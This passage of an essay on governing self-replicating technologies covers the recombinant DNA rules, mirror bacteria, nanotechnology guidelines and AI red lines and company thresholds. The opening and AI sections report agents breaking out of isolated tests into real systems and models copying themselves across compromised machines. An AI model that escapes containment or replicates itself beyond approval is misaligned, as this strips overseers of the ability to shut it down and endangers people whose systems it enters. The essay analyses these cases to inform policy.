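These incidents show how containment can fail. Agents reached real systems from tests that were meant to be separate from them, and a test of self-replication could go wrong in the same way. Guan and colleagues used enforced network controls and isolation for this reason. The incidents were not outbreaks, because the agents did not copy themselves. An intruder of this kind can do serious harm, but people can end the intrusion by shutting down the agents the developer is running.

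The lack of known cases is also less reassuring than it would have been in 2025. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 nearly always failed to leave a working copy on machines it broke into, while Opus 4.6 usually succeeded. An intrusion by a recent model could therefore lead to replication much more easily, if the agent had a reason to copy a model and could get the weights.

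## Rules built on the distinction

People have responded to the possibility of runaway replication in four ways: they have refused to build replicators, built them so that they cannot survive outside the lab, watched for their spread, or agreed to restrict them once they pass a test. Biologists had to choose first, because the organisms they worked on could already replicate.

### Asilomar and the weakened bacterium

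In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A bacterium that receives a new gene copies it every time it divides, and nobody knew how well such bacteria would survive in a sewer or a person's gut. In February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause.

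*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they were to work behind airlocks, shower on the way out, and filter or burn the exhaust air.

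Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to limit spread more than any of these measures. Researchers would put the new genes into bacteria too delicate to survive in nature, using carriers that could not pass to other bacteria. These bacteria should die even if someone spills them, whereas an airlock works only if people use it correctly. But researchers had to test each strain rigorously before relying on it.

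The best-known strain, χ1776, came from Roy Curtiss's laboratory at the University of Alabama. It was a form of *E. coli* that needed nutrients scarce in the human gut, and bile killed it. Under guidelines the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, a strain qualified for this grade of containment only if no more than about one cell in 100 million could survive outside laboratory conditions.

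Ten litres of dense culture can hold about 10^13 bacteria, so even at a survival rate of one in 10^8, roughly 100,000 would survive. If a strain had two independent weaknesses, each with that survival rate, the expected number of survivors would fall to 10^13 × 10^-8 × 10^-8, or 0.001. The arithmetic helps explain why Berg and colleagues treated large cultures as riskier. They wanted researchers to defer any experiment with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products, along with work on toxin genes and on DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

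The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, but it had no such power over private companies. Jacobstein (2006) notes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that privately funded researchers continued to submit their plans for review anyway. The NIH gradually relaxed the rules. The absence of a disaster does not prove that the rules prevented one, because many of the restricted experiments may have been harmless. The rules did allow the research to continue while scientists found out whether those experiments were safe.

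### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and one could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, recommended that nobody do so. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might respond only weakly to mirror microbes. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have more difficulty using some food, but *E. coli* can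 grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, so a mirror version could too.

A mirror bacterium might grow no faster than an ordinary one and still spread further, because fewer of its copies would die. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They describe their analysis as uncertain, and most of them were sceptical at first.

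Adamala and colleagues reject the Asilomar precaution of making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Evolution or human error could defeat the dependence, and adding several dependencies would make escape less likely but not impossible. Someone could also remove the safeguards on purpose, which Adamala and colleagues think would be comparatively easy once the first mirror bacterium existed, or follow the published method to build one without safeguards.

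The Asilomar solution suited *E. coli* better than it would suit mirror bacteria, mainly because someone could deliberately remove the safeguards. Undoing the changes to χ1776 would have produced an ordinary laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, whereas undoing the changes to a mirror bacterium would produce an organism against which most living things may have little defence.

A ban would also give up little, because mirror bacteria appear to have few uses. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living cells. Adamala and colleagues therefore want no new restrictions on most mirror molecules. They would stop research shortly before replication becomes possible, by preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists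 would stop earlier, because they think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* likewise rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror organisms as extraordinarily high.

Most decisions since 2024 have been recommendations or voluntary commitments. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary pledges as a first step towards government regulation.

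The United States adopted a firmer rule in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly turns into prohibited research, its leader must stop the work at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

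The policy does not ban privately funded work. A university that takes federal money has to report such work each year, but a private laboratory that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop all American research of this kind. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because there may be few of them and the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. They identify three kinds of people who might try to create mirror life anyway: those who reject the warnings, those who think they can control the risk, and those who want a weapon. They urge the United States to work with China on collective restraint, and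 to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years, which leaves time to negotiate. But writers in Think Global Health warn that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough, because once the technology works, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

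### Relinquishing nanotechnology

In 2000, Bill Joy proposed a much broader refusal to build, in which people would relinquish technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He accepted that inspectors would need unusual access to private companies, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

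Freitas and Merkle discuss a version of this argument aimed at molecular assemblers, in which governments should block all research because someone might use the results to do extraordinary damage. Jacobstein argues against such a ban, partly because open societies might stop their research while others continued. He adds that governments can limit access to uranium, but nanomachines would use carbon, which is everywhere. The technology might also relieve poverty and disease, and he thinks these benefits should not be given up lightly, "particularly by those least affected". Ray Kurzweil adds that only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban, and he favours giving up a few dangerous applications instead.

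The objection that others would continue applies equally to mirror life, but a country that forgoes mirror bacteria loses little even if another country cheats. Joy, by contrast, asked countries to give up work in fields that might transform medicine and manufacturing. His proposal also covered so much ordinary research that inspectors would have struggled to say what counted as a violation.

The Foresight Institute took a narrower approach, drafting guidelines for researchers after a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. In the June 2000 draft, the institute used the NIH rules as a model and asked the field to adopt its own controls before others imposed them. The first development principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

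The 2006 version defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the equipment to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and a means of interpreting them. Jacobstein recommends against designs that could evolve or use living things as raw material. Developers could make other replicators safer by combining controls, such as encrypted instructions sent from outside the device and dependence on a fuel that does not occur in nature. Freitas and Merkle had catalogued 137 properties of replicator designs, and Jacobstein treats each as a possible place to build in a control.

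These guidelines had less effect on practice than the NIH rules could have, because no nanotechnologist had a replicator to contain, whereas biologists in 1975 were waiting to start experiments. The guidelines were also voluntary, and Jacobstein conceded that a determined and sophisticated group might, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator that could live in the wild. He suggested preparing an "immune system" of defensive machines, but admitted that an attacker might turn it against its owners.

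He was also wary of treaties. In his view, molecular manufacturing is more like chemistry than like chemical weapons, so a treaty should cover particular weapons, not the underlying technology. If the rules were too strict, countries that obeyed them would fall behind those that did not.

### Freitas's ban and his satellites

Freitas proposed both a ban and surveillance. At the end of his 2000 paper on grey goo, he called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators built from non-biological hardware. He exempted biological research, which the NIH guidelines already covered, and computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Freitas asked people to give up far less than Joy did, because industry did not need foraging replicators.

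He also wanted satellites to scan the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots. Later, if nanotechnology advanced far enough, people would sample land, sea and air for nanomachines. He thought soil sampling would almost certainly give early warning of replicators growing on rock, since they would look different from both mineral grains and microbes.

The satellites Freitas proposed would look for waste heat, so they might miss replicators as efficient as those Finney imagined. Surveillance also helps only if someone can respond to what it detects, so Freitas proposed a long research programme on defences. Adamala and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences against mirror bacteria. They support research on detection and treatments, but think that nobody could deploy countermeasures throughout the world's ecosystems on the scale required.

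### Red lines for AI

AI researchers borrowed the name and the setting of the biologists' conference. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a meeting at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It does not specify the measures, whereas the biologists had named strains, volumes and types of laboratory, so scientists could check whether a colleague was complying.

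In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a set of red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

The Beijing wording is stricter than it looks because it covers what a system is able to do. A developer would have to keep the ability out of the model or surround the model with barriers, even if the model never tried to copy itself. In Palisade's test of May 2026, an agent running an open-weight model copied itself across three more machines after a single prompt. People had approved the experiment and prepared the machines, so it's debatable whether the agent crossed the line, but it needed little help with the copying itself. The signatories had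 no means of enforcing the line.

European Union law addresses self-replication, but only as one risk among many. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that make copies of themselves. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists self-replication among the possible sources of "loss of control", one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The code does not forbid models that can replicate, but it requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and to apply safeguards if a model exceeds it.

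Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act binds every company that offers such models in the EU, whether or not it has signed, and the European Commission can impose fines. The European rules therefore have more force than the Beijing statement, but they leave developers much more discretion.

### How two companies moved the threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied stricter security and deployment rules to dangerous capabilities, including early signs of autonomous replication. The test tasks included writing a simple worm that used a language model, and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. A model would reach the threshold if it succeeded at least 10 per cent of the time on half of the tasks.

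OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a similar category called model autonomy. If a model could, when told to, replicate and become difficult to shut down, OpenAI would rate it "high" and not deploy it until safeguards reduced the rating. If it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, OpenAI would rate it "critical" and not develop it further unless safeguards reduced the risk.

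Both companies later reduced the role of replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint based on software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparation of safeguards, rather than automatically apply stricter rules as before. The company regarded this level of autonomy as a step towards real danger, which would come when systems could greatly accelerate AI research or pay for large numbers of their own copies. It kept a formal threshold for AI research and has revised the policy several times since.

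In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its "research categories", which it would study without the same obligations as the categories it tracked. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI judged that replication did not yet meet all of these criteria. It continued to track hacking and AI self-improvement, and defined the replication category to exclude harm that depended on either.

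There is a reasonable case for these changes. An early replication test mostly measures general skill with computers, not the ability to earn money or evade investigators. A threshold for AI research may catch the more serious danger from agents inside AI companies. If replication requires hacking, a threshold for hacking may also catch it.

Before either change, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon had argued the opposite in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). They feared that the first agents to spread might be impossible to recall and could improve while outside human control. On this view, the ability deserves its own threshold because the harm may be irreversible even if the first agents are not very capable.

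The 2026 experiments support part of this reply. A model with 27 billion parameters copied itself from machine to machine, although it was far from able to take over AI research. A company that watches only for the ability to automate research could therefore miss replication by a weaker model. But the experiments used prepared targets, so they do not show that the companies' original thresholds marked the point where models became dangerous.

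### Which rules can hold

A rule is easiest to enforce when the people who must follow it need something from the enforcer. The table compares the main rules on that basis.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What happens to violators | Who could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Researchers with federal money | They lose grants | Private laboratories |
| US ban on funding mirror organisms, 2026 | Recipients of federal money | They lose funding for up to five years | Private and foreign laboratories |
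| Foresight Guidelines, 1999–2006 | Nobody | Colleagues may disapprove | Anyone able to build a replicator |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Nobody | Nothing formal | Any developer or user |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies offering powerful models in the EU | The Commission can fine them | Users of models already released |
| Company frameworks | The company that writes each one | The company decides | Its competitors, or the company itself by rewriting it |

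Scarce materials also make regulation easier. Adamala and colleagues recommend monitoring purchases of the chemical units needed for mirror DNA, and ensuring that any laboratory would still have to complete several difficult and expensive steps to make a mirror bacterium. Nobody has yet completed those steps, so a ban can still apply to everyone who might try.

Open-weight models weaken the position of AI regulators because a developer cannot withdraw a released model, even if testers then discover that it can replicate. Most company frameworks were written for models that the company runs and can switch off, and they do not cover a capable model that a competitor has published.

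The EU's law covers powerful open-weight models, but it presumes that a model is powerful enough for the strictest duties only if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 27 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

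A threshold can still work for open-weight models if developers apply it before release and test the model with its refusals removed and with scaffolding as good as an attacker's. Unlike creating a mirror bacterium, running such a test need not be a release in itself, provided that the isolation holds. Isolation failed in several incidents in 2026. For models that are already public, the remaining rules have to apply instead to the companies that rent out computers, which can check their customers, and to the owners of vulnerable machines, who can patch them.
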